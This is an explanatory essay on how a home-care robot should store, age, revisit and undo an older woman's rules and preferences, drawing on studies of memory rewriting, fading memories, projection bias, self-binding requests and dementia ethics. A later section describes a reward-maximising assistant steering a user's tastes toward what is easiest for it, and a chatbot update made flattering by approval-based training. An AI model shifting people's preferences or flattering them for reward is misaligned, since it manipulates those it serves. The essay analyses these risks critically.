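These figures come from ten households and 2,480 questions for each kind of memory. The top three do not differ reliably, so notes added no measurable benefit once the model had access to the sightings. The simple list beat both kinds of notes, partly because the robot updated it after every room. When the researchers updated the list only at night, like the notes, it led to the right room on the first guess about as often as the notes with conditions did.

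The difference grew when the illness came back. On the first day of the first illness, the simple list's accuracy for objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points, but on the first day of the second it fell by only 31. The drops for the two memories with sightings also roughly halved, from 47 to 25 points without notes and from 57 to 29 with them. The robots that relied on notes were hardly better prepared the second time. Their accuracy fell by 51 points and then 48 with the notes with conditions, and by 66 and then 63 with the playbook.

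Wang and Srivastava checked whether old sightings explained this by running the test again and deleting every sighting from the first illness as it arrived. The simple list's second drop grew to 61 points, about as large as the first. The models with sightings lost only part of their advantage. But keeping old records may not be enough by itself, since the version of the list that the robot updated only at night fell by 41 points at the first illness and 47 at the second.

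A week after the first recovery, the three memories that included notes contained 426 notes that placed an object where it had gone during the illness. Of these, 133 used the word "always", 238 gave a time of day, and 12 recorded that somebody was at home. The model had seen a glass by the bed in the afternoon, for example, and recorded the time of day, but none of the 426 notes mentioned that anyone had been ill.

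In a further test, the night before the illness, the researchers told the model in one sentence that a resident was sick and staying at home. The model then predicted where that person's things would go, and for 47 of 59 questions the next day, the object was in a room it had named. But in seven of eight runs, it later dropped the illness from its notes. In the run with the best predictions, it did so within one night. It had observed the resident in the office once, and it rejected the illness as unsupported. In the same update, it recorded that the glass was on the nightstand without linking this to the illness.

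The evidence about the second illness is limited to three households, with four to 11 relevant questions in each on the first day, and the same resident had the same illness both times. The study also tests where objects are, not what people want. A robot that looks in the wrong room can detect its mistake within a minute, but if it brings Ruth coffee when she would rather have tea, she may drink it without correcting the robot. Memories of preferences could well do worse for that reason.

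The lesson for Ruth's profile still seems sound. In a file with one value per key, like CarryOn's, the entry would change from coffee to tea and back to coffee, and by next winter there would be no record of the tea. A dated entry such as "tea, 3–12 November, had a cold" would remain. When she recovers, the robot can stop applying the tea rule without deleting it, then suggest tea the next time she has a cold.

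The simulated robot's sightings took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, so storage is not an obstacle. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a log of sightings records which room Ruth was in and when, and a controlling relative would want to read that. The robot can keep only the few observations that support a rule, but it will then sometimes discard one that turns out to matter.

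### Notes that wear out with rewriting

Written memories can also get worse when nothing in the world has changed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which are grid puzzles where the solver works out a hidden rule from examples. The model solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then showed it the same puzzles with the correct solutions, one at a time, and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After repeated rounds, it solved only 54% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating caused the decline.

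On a longer stream of puzzles, Zhang and colleagues restricted how the model could change its notes. It solved 43% of the puzzles when it could rewrite notes and 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them. When it could only add notes, without seeing the earlier ones, it solved 70%. It solved 77% when it had no notes, only the raw records of past puzzles.

Stronger models have the same problem. The researchers let a coding agent manage its own memory freely. With GPT-5.5, the agent's score rose from 78% of puzzles solved without memory to 80% with it, but fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, the score rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory.

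One cause, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that each rewrite tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. The notes about the sick resident lost their reason in much the same way. CarryOn's background summariser regularly changes a profile, and small losses could add up. If a nightly rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a condition such as "while the painters are here", the condition has less than a 3% chance of surviving a year.

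Puzzles are a harsher test than a household profile because the model has to extract a general method from each one, whereas "No sugar in Ruth's tea" can be copied unchanged every night. Repeated rewriting probably does the most damage to rules with conditions, which keep a phase from becoming a permanent rule. A maker can prevent most of this damage by letting the model propose additions and removals while ordinary code copies every other line exactly. The robot should also keep Ruth's own words in the origin record so that it can compare the current rule with what she said.

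### Letting a rule fade

Instead of deciding when a phase has ended, a robot could give every memory a lifespan and let it fade unless something renews it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built such a system at Samsung Research America. It stores facts about a user in a small set of extra weights attached to a language model. They sort the facts into five classes:

| Class | How long a fact stays true | What it might be for Ruth |
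|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90 days to ten years | Her former profession |
| Routine | 2–21 days, but it keeps recurring | Her morning drink |
| Contested | Until a new value replaces it | Her current exercises |
| Transient | 1–10 days | Today's lunch |
| One-shot | 15–90 days | A trip she has booked |

For each new fact, a small controller network determines whether to store it, how strongly, and with which of five decay times *T*. After *t* days, the stored weights have shrunk to exp(−*t*/*T*) of their original size.

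| *T*, in days | 10% faded after | 30% faded after |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 days | 9 days |
| 100 | 11 days | 36 days |
| 400 | 42 days | 143 days |
| 1,600 | 169 days | 571 days |
| 20,000 | 5.8 years | 19.5 years |

Recall drops sharply even though the weights fade smoothly. In a test with ordinary sentences, the system recalled 88–96% of firmly stored facts when their weights had faded by 10%. It recalled at most 19% after a 30% fade and none after a 50% fade. With a *T* of 100, a rule would work reliably for a week and a half and be almost gone by the fifth week.

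Choosing *T* is the hard part. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh estimate that a fact's wording alone could explain at most 36% of the variation in how stable such facts are (an R² of 0.36). The rest depends on the person. Two users might describe their morning drink in the same words, yet one keeps it for years and the other changes it every fortnight. The study's users were synthetic, so the exact figure may not hold for real people. The result still supports the earlier doubt about CarryOn's durability filter, which evaluates only the remark. The Samsung controller also uses the user's history and the memory's existing contents.

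Ordinary *continual learning*, a family of methods for teaching a model new things without losing old ones, doesn't help a robot recognize that a preference has expired, so a robot trained only to retain things would keep bringing Ruth tea indefinitely. The best such method in the comparison recalled 82% of facts that were still true but never answered "unknown" about a fact that had expired. In the corresponding test, the Samsung system recalled 68% and correctly answered "unknown" 59% of the time.

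The Samsung system recalled only about a third of the stable facts that were still true, a weakness that matters more in a home. Facts share space in the extra weights, so storing a short-lived fact can make the system lose an older one in the same place sooner. In a small sample, the stable facts it recalled had last come up an average of 19 days earlier, compared with 537 days for those it had lost. Reserving separate space for long-lived facts raised recall to 70% or more but took twice the memory.

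If Ruth mentions her nut allergy once and the robot keeps nuts away from her, she has no reason to mention it again. Her silence doesn't show that the rule has expired. An inferred habit is different because it consists of behaviour, so if Ruth stops going to bed at ten, the robot no longer has evidence for that habit.

Memories can also fade without being stored in a model's weights. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also tested plain-text memories. With the correct lifespan for every fact, these scored 64% with the same small language model and 82% with a much larger one, compared with 56% for the complete Samsung system. The test's creators supplied those lifespans, whereas a home robot would have to work them out. But a written profile can hold end dates as easily as rules, and Ruth can read it.

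| Stored rule | How it should age |
|---|---|
| "Never give me anything with nuts." | It doesn't fade |
| "Leave the hall light on every night." | It doesn't fade, but the robot asks if Ruth keeps switching the light off |
| "Keep this door shut while the painters are here." | It ends when the painters leave |
| Ruth has tea when she has a cold (inferred) | The robot sets it aside when she recovers and suggests tea at the next cold |
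| Ruth goes to bed at ten (inferred) | It fades over some weeks unless she keeps doing it |

### What people say while hungry, cold or angry

Ruth comes in from the snow and tells her home robot, "From now on, keep the flat at 24 degrees." She means it as a standing instruction, but she is predicting what she will want in the coming weeks while she is cold. People tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, a mistake economists call *projection bias*.

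In a classic study, *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered at a set time one week later. Some chose their snack straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The hungry employees picked more chocolate, crisps and nuts and fewer apples and bananas. People did allow for how hungry they expected to be at delivery, but their hunger when choosing still affected what they picked.

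de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers’ Food Preferences*, found the same with money at stake. Shoppers bid for cheese that the researchers would deliver the next day, either before or after lunch. They bid while hungry, ate until they were full, and bid again. They offered more when hungry, even for cheese that would arrive after lunch. Everyone bid in that order, so some of the fall could have another cause, but bids hardly changed between the last rounds before the meal or between those after it.

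Cold weather has a similar effect on shopping. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimates that if the temperature was 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day a customer ordered a winter item, the chance that they returned it rose by 3.95 percent. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* draws on more than 40 million vehicle sales and finds that the choice of a convertible or a four-wheel drive depends strongly on the weather that day. One day's weather could understandably sway Ruth's choice of thermostat setting too.

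Anger complicates this, because its effects can outlast it. Andrade and Ariely, in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, showed 110 students a video that made them either angry or happy. Each student then received an unfair offer for splitting some money, and rejecting it would leave both sides with nothing. After a neutral task to let the feeling pass, the students made offers of their own. According to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management*, those who had been angry still showed a preference for fairness, even though their anger had subsided and they had a new partner. Andrade and Ariely's explanation is that people look back at what they did, conclude that it reflects their values, and act consistently with it.

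This affects how the robot should check a rule later. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her son Tom and says, "Don't let Tom in any more." If the robot asks the next day, "You said yesterday that you don't want Tom here. Is that right?", it reminds her of a position she may then defend. "Would you like Tom to come on Sunday?" gives her a better chance to say what she wants now. The experiment involved small sums and strangers, so we can only guess whether it applies to family quarrels, but the neutral question is no harder to ask.

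Asking Ana instead wouldn't solve the problem. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness*, a review of research, reports that people who decide for a patient may project their own present preferences onto the patient's future. It also cites a study in which people with dementia and their family carers agreed more about the patient's present health than about imagined future health. Ana may be able to tell whether her mother is cold this evening but still misjudge what her mother will want in March.

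Ruth's rules about herself should still take effect at once. The robot turns the heating up, marks the rule as provisional, and asks again when she is warm, for example, "Is 24 still comfortable, or shall I turn it down?" It doesn't need to read her face or voice to know when to do this. It can work out from the clock that she hasn't eaten since breakfast, and from the thermometer that she has just come in from minus five. Instead of judging whether she is angry, the robot can always ask once more, a day later, about any new rule that shuts out a friend or relative.

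The follow-up question may irritate Ruth, who has the right to decide for herself. People sometimes say in anger what they were too timid to say before, so a provisional rule should stay in force unless she changes it. If she doesn't answer, Tom stays out. If the rule she set in anger ended somebody's remote access to the flat, the robot shouldn't ask her to reconsider, because the question could sound like pressure to restore that access.

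## When a person's earlier and later wishes conflict

One afternoon Ruth tells the robot, "From now on, don't bring me cigarettes after ten at night, even if I ask." At half past ten that night, she asks for one. Both wishes are clear, so methods for detecting a change of mind don't help, and the robot will go against one of her instructions whether or not it brings the cigarette.

### Asking to be refused

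In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) examined self-binding requests, in which a person wants her later wishes not to count. Wishes normally change during the day without any conflict. Someone who isn't hungry after breakfast can still plan a good dinner, because she wants her evening appetite to count. In Schelling's example, a traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film may ask for a hotel room with a television so that he can watch it, or make a self-binding request for a room without one so that he can't.

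The case for storing Ruth's rule is that people already restrict their own later choices in other ways. They put the alarm clock across the room or, as Schelling notes in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, let a trusted friend police their cigarettes. A robot could do the friend's job at any hour. Refusing to store the rule would also limit Ruth's freedom, since part of being free is being able to commit oneself. Schelling sees a gap in the law, which lets people make binding promises to others but not to themselves. An American weight-loss camp, for example, can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if the guest arranged in advance to be held.

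Schelling also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Jon Elster for choosing between the two wishes. A person typically plans ahead in one frame of mind and thinks only of the moment in the other, and Elster takes this as a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. This favours the afternoon rule if, at night, Ruth thinks only about her next cigarette. But if she also uses the night to plan, by asking the robot to put a packet by her bed for tomorrow, then she is planning in both frames of mind and Elster's test doesn't favour either wish.

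The case against is that the robot would be refusing a competent adult's present request. Schelling admits to a bias when he sides with the person who set the alarm clock, because he writes only when he is awake. A designer who isn't craving nicotine has a similar bias. Circumstances can also change, as they would if Ruth learned that she was terminally ill and saw no point in abstaining. Schelling worries most that other people may coerce someone into a "voluntary" restriction. Ana could threaten to stop paying for the robot unless her mother gives up smoking at night. Schelling doesn't reach a verdict, but recommends cautious experiments with safeguards.

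Nobody may set a rule that blocks its own withdrawal, so the robot can't promise to refuse indefinitely, but it can make Ruth wait. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (Schelling, 1984) recommends rules that require a person to give notice before a relapse and let them withdraw that notice in the meantime. *Early Decisions* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues) discusses similar rules for shops, such as delivering cigarettes some time after the purchase or letting smokers choose their own limits in advance. In the paper's formal model, such rules work best when people want different things, because each person knows her own preferences, while a tax treats everyone alike.

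To illustrate the effect of waiting with invented numbers, suppose nine in ten of Ruth's late requests come from cravings. A craving lasts 15 minutes on average and has the same chance of ending in each minute it lasts. The other one in ten comes from a settled wish that doesn't fade.

| Wait | Cravings that outlast it | Share of remaining requests that are settled wishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
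| 30 minutes | 14% | 45% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 86% |

An hour's wait would filter out nearly all the cravings, and it would delay a settled wish by only an hour. Real cravings vary, so Ruth should choose the length of the wait herself. The robot could then store her rule under four conditions.

| Term | For Ruth's cigarettes | Problem it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | The robot won't fetch cigarettes between ten and seven, but it doesn't hide them or stop her getting one | The rule interferes with something nobody foresaw |
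| End date | The rule lapses after four weeks unless she renews it | Her reasons no longer hold |
| Slow route out | At night, the robot brings a cigarette if she still wants it after an hour; by day, she can cancel the rule at once | She has really changed her mind |
| Her own idea | If Ana proposed the rule, Ruth can end it at once at any hour | Pressure from her family |

These terms don't remove every problem. Ana could tell her mother to present the idea as her own. And the wait should be much shorter if Ruth can't fetch a cigarette herself.

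### A routine Ruth no longer remembers asking for

Suppose Ruth also says, "Take me for a walk after lunch every day, even if I grumble." Four years later she has dementia, doesn't remember saying this, and pushes her coat away.

While people are well, their earlier wishes seem to be a fairly good guide. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 participants saw what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 488 agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers first may have encouraged them to agree. The result also doesn't show how far to trust an earlier wish once illness has changed the person.

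Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defends the decisions a person made while competent. He argues that we let people make bad choices because autonomy lets them shape their lives around their own values. The common explanation, that people know their own interests best, doesn't account for why we let smokers smoke when they themselves think they would be better off stopping. In his view, people with serious dementia can no longer shape their lives in this way, so their present choices lack the authority that autonomy gives, but the decisions they made while competent about how others should treat them if they became demented still have it. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*.

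He tests the idea with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one to save his life. The man then needs blood and asks for it.

| His condition when he asks | What Dworkin thinks doctors should do |
|---|---|
| Competent | Give him the blood |
| Competent, but certain to be appalled tomorrow | Give him the blood |
| Temporarily deranged, and certain to be appalled on recovering | Withhold it |

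A competent change of mind therefore cancels the earlier instruction. When Ruth asks for the cigarettes at half past ten, she is craving nicotine but still competent, so on Dworkin's argument her later request overrides the earlier one. This is another reason for the robot to delay rather than refuse outright.

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues against Dworkin that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Slides published by the National Academies give further reasons to limit such directives. People tend to overestimate how much an illness will reduce their well-being, and a binding directive stops them from revising their preferences once they are in the new situation.

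Some critics argue that the person with dementia is a different person, and that the earlier one had no right to decide for them. BMJ's *Advance decisions in dementia* (2018) objects that we would then have little claim to our own property from one minute to the next. Dworkin believes that a person's identity survives dementia, and concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't. The philosopher Jaworska disputes his premise that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that most philosophers give decisive weight to the preferences patients had at the onset of dementia, while clinical practice favours those they express later.

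The two sides disagree less about the walk than one might expect. Dresser's concern for present interests means finding out whether Ruth enjoys the walk once she is outside, and dropping it if it only upsets her. Dworkin's argument gives her old instruction some authority if she meant it to cover life with dementia. But he also accepts that thwarting people can upset them enough to do more harm than good, and the robot would have to push Ruth into a coat to enforce this rule. The robot should offer the walk, accept her refusal and offer again the next day. Meanwhile, Pavel can find out whether her shoes hurt.

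The dispute matters more when the robot could follow the old rule without using force. Suppose Ruth had been a vegetarian for fifty years out of conviction and had told the robot never to serve her meat. Now she sees Pavel's ham sandwich and asks for one. Dworkin's argument favours making her a cheese sandwich, because the ban expresses values she built her life around. Dresser's view, if we extend it from life-and-death decisions to everyday ones like this, favours giving her the ham sandwich.

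The robot should leave this choice to Ruth's registered representative. Until the representative decides, it could give her the ham without storing a new preference, and never be the one to suggest meat. That default leans towards Dresser's view, and Ruth should be able to choose a different default while she is well.

### What older people and their carers say

Philosophers mostly discuss such conflicts in medical treatment. For *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2017) ran 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK about everyday conflicts with a robot. The 123 participants were older people, relatives or friends who provide care, and professional carers. In one scenario, a robot keeps encouraging Marie, who has leg ulcers, to walk to the window. She ignores it and tells the nurse that she is moving around more.

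Participants wanted compromise, persuasion and negotiation, but many doubted that a robot could do these well. If no compromise worked, the older participants tended to let the older person's wish prevail. Professional carers were less willing to give way. Participants thought that a robot should press someone only for a limited time. They worried that Marie could become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her a drink to make her walk to the kitchen.

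Many also thought that people who had agreed to have the robot should accept what it does, which gives Ruth's earlier instructions some weight. Draper and Sorell build on this by proposing an agreement, made before the robot arrives, that explains what it can do and how the person can refuse to cooperate, with a trial period first. If the person keeps ignoring the agreement, someone should talk to them about whether it still suits them.

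Most participants made an exception for serious danger and wanted the robot to call for help if someone fell and couldn't get up, even against that person's wishes. Liedo (2024), however, argues in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* that robots for competent older people should never act paternalistically. A workable compromise is to let Ruth set how long the robot waits before calling, within limits she accepts when the robot arrives.

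The focus groups considered robots for mentally able people who live alone, so they reveal little about dementia or about a flat with Ana and Leo in it. In *What helps, what hinders?*, focus groups discussed a robot for group therapy with people who have dementia, and they too said that participation should be voluntary and refusals handled respectfully. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* argues that others can still take account of a person's preferences when they can no longer communicate them. If Ruth pushes the coat away, her robot should treat that as a refusal even if she says nothing.

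### When the robot changes what Ruth wants

So far, Ruth's wishes have changed for her own reasons, but a robot that cooks, reminds her of things and makes suggestions every day can change them too. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 248 publications on social robots for older people. The possible benefits it lists include sustaining an independent and established lifestyle, and the hazards include growing dependency and barriers to autonomous decisions.

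Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by easing her worries about health than by helping her eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

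The usual model of decisions over time is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* adds a preference state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods.

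1. The robot is in situation *s*, and the person is in preference state *θ*.
2. The robot takes an action, *a*.
3. The rule *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) gives the probability of each new situation *s*′ and new preference state *θ*′. The robot's action can therefore change what the person wants.
4. A reward function scores the step, but there is a different function for each preference state, so the same dinner can get a high score under one and a low score under another.

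The robot aims to maximise total reward, but the designer first has to choose which preference state to use to calculate that reward. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best under every preference state the person could reach.

Suppose the robot makes Ruth two dinners, and soup is the easiest meal for it to make. Ruth starts out liking variety, but after a dinner of soup she wants only soup. Any other dinner keeps or restores her taste for variety. She would rate the meals as follows:

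| Ruth's preference state | Soup | Stew | A sandwich she makes herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes variety | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Wants only soup | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The total for each plan depends on when we ask her.

| Two dinners | Rated by her wishes at each dinner | Rated by her wishes at the start | Rated by her wishes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, soup | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
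| Soup, stew | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Stew, soup | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Stew, stew | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A robot that maximises Ruth's satisfaction at each dinner serves soup twice. It loses 3 points on the first evening and gains 4 on the second because her taste has changed. Nobody programmed it to narrow her tastes, and she does enjoy the second bowl. The incentive to serve soup is much stronger over 30 dinners, where soup every night scores 293 points and stew scores 180.

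Using Ruth's initial wishes avoids this result but can cause *lock-in*. If the robot first learned her tastes in a week when she wanted only soup, it would go on serving soup, and would steer her back to it if she recovered her taste for variety. A robot that plans only one dinner ahead would also serve stew here. But Carroll and colleagues point out that short-sighted systems can still favour clickbait, which attracts people now and erodes their trust later.

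"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The table applies each definition to Ruth's dinners, assuming that she would have kept her varied tastes without the robot.

| Definition | What counts | Ruth's two dinners | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her wishes at each moment | Soup, soup | Rewards changing her wishes |
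| Final reward | Her wishes at the end | Soup, soup | Rewards changing them even more |
| Initial reward | Her wishes at the start | Stew, stew | Can lock her in, or make her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | The wishes she would have had without the robot | Stew, stew | Can still allow unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her wishes at each moment, if the robot leaves their development unchanged | Stew, stew | Often leaves the robot doing nothing |
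| Myopic reward | The next step only | Stew, stew | Can still reward influence, and limits what the robot can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of wishes that someone has judged correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Plans at least as good as having no robot, under every preference state | Sandwiches | Often leaves the robot doing nothing |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. Two sandwiches score 10 whether Ruth wants only soup or likes variety. Every plan with a cooked dinner scores below 10 in at least one of those cases, so the robot leaves her to make sandwiches. Stew twice scores 2 if she wants only soup. If she likes variety, soup twice scores 6 and one of each scores 9.

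Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight definitions fails in some cases, either by permitting unwanted influence or by being too cautious to be useful. Several still lead to stew in this example, which looks like a good answer. The researchers use examples as simple as this one and assume that the designer knows how a person's wishes will change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even full knowledge doesn't settle whose wishes should count. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory.

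Some evidence suggests that training on approval can produce flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it was too agreeable, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode showed that users' ratings can make a model worse, but not that the model changed its users. It also involved a chatbot, whereas a home robot could influence people through what it cooks and what it leaves within reach.

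*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit such influence without banning it. The designer would estimate how a person's preferences develop with the system and under a baseline, and measure the difference. Separate limits would apply to the shift in a single step and the total shift over time. If Ruth would have a 10% chance of wanting only soup after a month without the robot, and a 40% chance after a month with it, the 30-percentage-point difference would count toward the limit on the total shift. The baseline is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the month Ruth would have had without the robot. A maker can at least avoid training the robot on her approval of each meal, and have it keep offering dishes she used to like.

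### Whether preferences are the right target

The eight definitions all assume that the robot should satisfy somebody's preferences, but differ over which ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions that assumption. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often as they go along, and that preferences depend on context. "No cigarettes after ten" may come from Ruth's wish to sleep better, which the robot could also help with in other ways. If the robot stores only the preference, it can't tell when the reason for it no longer applies.

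They suggest that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good home help wouldn't serve soup every night just because the customer had stopped objecting. This approach avoids choosing between Ruth's preferences at different times, and it explains why the soup plan seems wrong even though it scores well.

A home robot has several roles, which can call for different responses to the same request. In Draper and Sorell's focus groups, participants who saw the robot as a servant expected it to obey, while those who compared it to a nurse thought it shouldn't help a man gamble online. If Ruth asks for a cigarette, a servant would fetch it, a nurse might refuse, and a friend might remind her of what she said that afternoon. The maker's idea of a good assistant may also replace Ruth's own wishes, which is the paternalism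 Liedo warns against.

Ruth could settle much of this in advance with the kind of agreement Draper and Sorell propose. While she is well, she can say which role she wants the robot to play in matters like smoking, food and exercise, how long it may press her, and who should decide if she no longer can. She should be able to revise the agreement for as long as she is competent, because her idea of a good helper may change too.

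## Storing rules so that they can be undone

Pavel thinks Ruth eats too much salt. No doctor has told her to cut down, but when he proposes "No salt for Ruth from now on", she agrees, and the robot stores the rule. A month later she is tired of bland soup and says, "Forget about the salt." The robot can delete one line from her profile in a moment, but it may still make her soup without salt.

### Four meanings of "undo"

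| What undoing can mean | In Ruth's kitchen | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the rule | "No salt for Ruth" disappears from her profile | Erase one line |
| Restoring the behaviour | Her soup has salt in it again | Stop using the rule and anything that has the same effect |
| Removing the conclusions | The robot no longer assumes she is on a diet | Trace what it derived from the rule |
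| Reversing the physical results | The stock cubes it threw away come back | Usually impossible, but it can buy more |

Deleting the rule doesn't always restore the robot's earlier behaviour, for example if the robot has already rewritten the soup recipe. A robot can also restore the behaviour while keeping the rule on record. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every revision of a memory, marks the current one with a movable tag, and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. This is enough if Ruth only wants salt in her soup, but not if she wants the information erased, because the old revisions are still stored.

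*Rollback* means returning the robot's behaviour to what it was before it stored a rule. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that editing a record doesn't necessarily undo a physical change, so the robot has to stop, look at the result and compensate where it can.

### How reversible a rule must be

Reversibility affects when the robot may store a rule without asking. In the earlier calculation, *W* was the cost of storing a rule that nobody wanted. We can split it into two parts:

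*W* = harm per day × days until someone withdraws the rule + harm that remains afterwards

Suppose Ruth looks at an advert and says, "Throw the insurance company's letters away." She may mean today's letters or all future ones. If the robot wrongly makes this a rule, the nuisance might be 0.05 a day for 20 days, or 1 in total. A lost renewal notice could also leave her uninsured, which we count as 49, so *W* is 50. Asking a question still counts as 0.5, so the robot should store the rule without asking only if it is more than 99% sure that she meant all future letters (1 − 0.5/50).

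If the robot instead keeps the letters in a box for two months before discarding them, Ruth can still find the notice. The remaining harm might fall to 1, which would lower *W* to 2 and the threshold to 75%.

The robot therefore needs less certainty before storing a rule if someone will soon notice the rule's effects and those effects will end when the rule does, as with the hall light. If a rule would make it discard, delete, spend or disclose something, the robot should ask first or find a reversible way to follow the rule. Disclosure is the hardest of these to make reversible, because if the robot tells Ana whenever her mother skips lunch, Ana will still know about those lunches after the rule is deleted.

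### What to record with each rule

A rollback depends on the rule's origin record. For the salt rule, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why the robot needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Pavel | Shows whose idea the rule was |
| Words | "No salt for Ruth from now on" | Lets the robot compare later versions with the original |
| Situation | Making lunch, no medical reason given | Shows whether the reason still holds |
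| Persons affected | Ruth, who agreed in private on day 1 | Shows who can withdraw the rule |
| Start | Day 2 | Separates what came before the rule from what came after |
| Review date | Day 90 | Prompts the robot to ask whether Ruth still wants it |
| Version | 1, active | Lets the robot restore an earlier version |
| Derived from it | Shopping list (day 9), soup recipe and diet note (day 15) | Shows what else to undo |

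Xu and colleagues likewise want each memory entry to record its source, time, revision history and owner. Without these details, a plan can change and nobody can explain why.

Some robot memory systems don't record these details. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks what each user already knows about a robot. Each entry has only a time and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a new entry replaces any sufficiently similar one. This is enough for deciding how much to explain, but a robot that stored household rules this way couldn't tell Ruth who had set a rule or restore the previous version.

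The record should also show whether somebody stated the rule or the robot inferred it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends separating users' statements from the system's interpretations and suggests linking each reply to the memories behind it. A home robot needs similar links for everything it writes, because it can fill in the "derived from it" field only if it notes which rules it was using at the time.

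### No salt for Ruth, day by day

On day 9, the robot removes stock cubes from the weekly order, switches to unsalted butter and throws away an open packet of cubes. On day 15, it replaces the stock in the leek soup recipe with water and lemon, and its nightly summariser adds "Ruth is on a low-salt diet" to her profile. Ruth also asks for fish on Fridays on day 12, and says on day 20 that she likes the lemon in the soup. She withdraws the salt rule on day 30.

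| Item | After plain deletion | After full rollback |
|---|---|---|
| "No salt for Ruth" | Gone | Gone |
| Weekly order without stock cubes or salted butter | Stays | The old order returns |
| Leek soup with water and lemon | Stays | The stock returns and the lemon stays |
| "Ruth is on a low-salt diet" | Stays | Gone |
| Fish on Fridays | Stays | Stays |
| The packet of stock cubes | Still gone | Still gone, but the robot orders more |

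Simply deleting the salt rule leaves Ruth's soup tasting the same on day 31 as on day 29. The summariser may also read the note about her diet and write the rule again. Ruth would reasonably conclude that the robot had ignored her.

Restoring a backup from day 1 would bring back the salt but lose fish on Fridays. To avoid that, the robot has to follow the links in the origin record:

1. It immediately stops using the rule and everything derived from it, including any order it is about to send.
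2. It restores the previous version of each derived item, or removes the item if there was none.
3. It keeps anything that somebody has since asked for independently, such as the lemon.
4. It tells Ruth what has changed, so that she can correct it.

### What current memory systems leave behind

Current assistants rarely manage this. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, each with up to three language models, on 135 requests to forget something in 50 long simulated conversations. To pass, a system had to forget what the user named, keep unrelated facts, still be able to learn similar facts, and withstand attempts to extract the old information. No system passed for more than 1.5% of the requests.

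That standard is stricter than Ruth needs, since she won't try to trick her robot. But even when the researchers asked directly about the forgotten information, the best result for a memory system was 41%, and most were below 20%. Some systems had no way to delete anything and stored the request as another remark. LangMem deleted too much with one of the models, including a street address nobody had asked it to forget. As with nightly rewrites, ordinary code should therefore make the change once the model has recognised the request.

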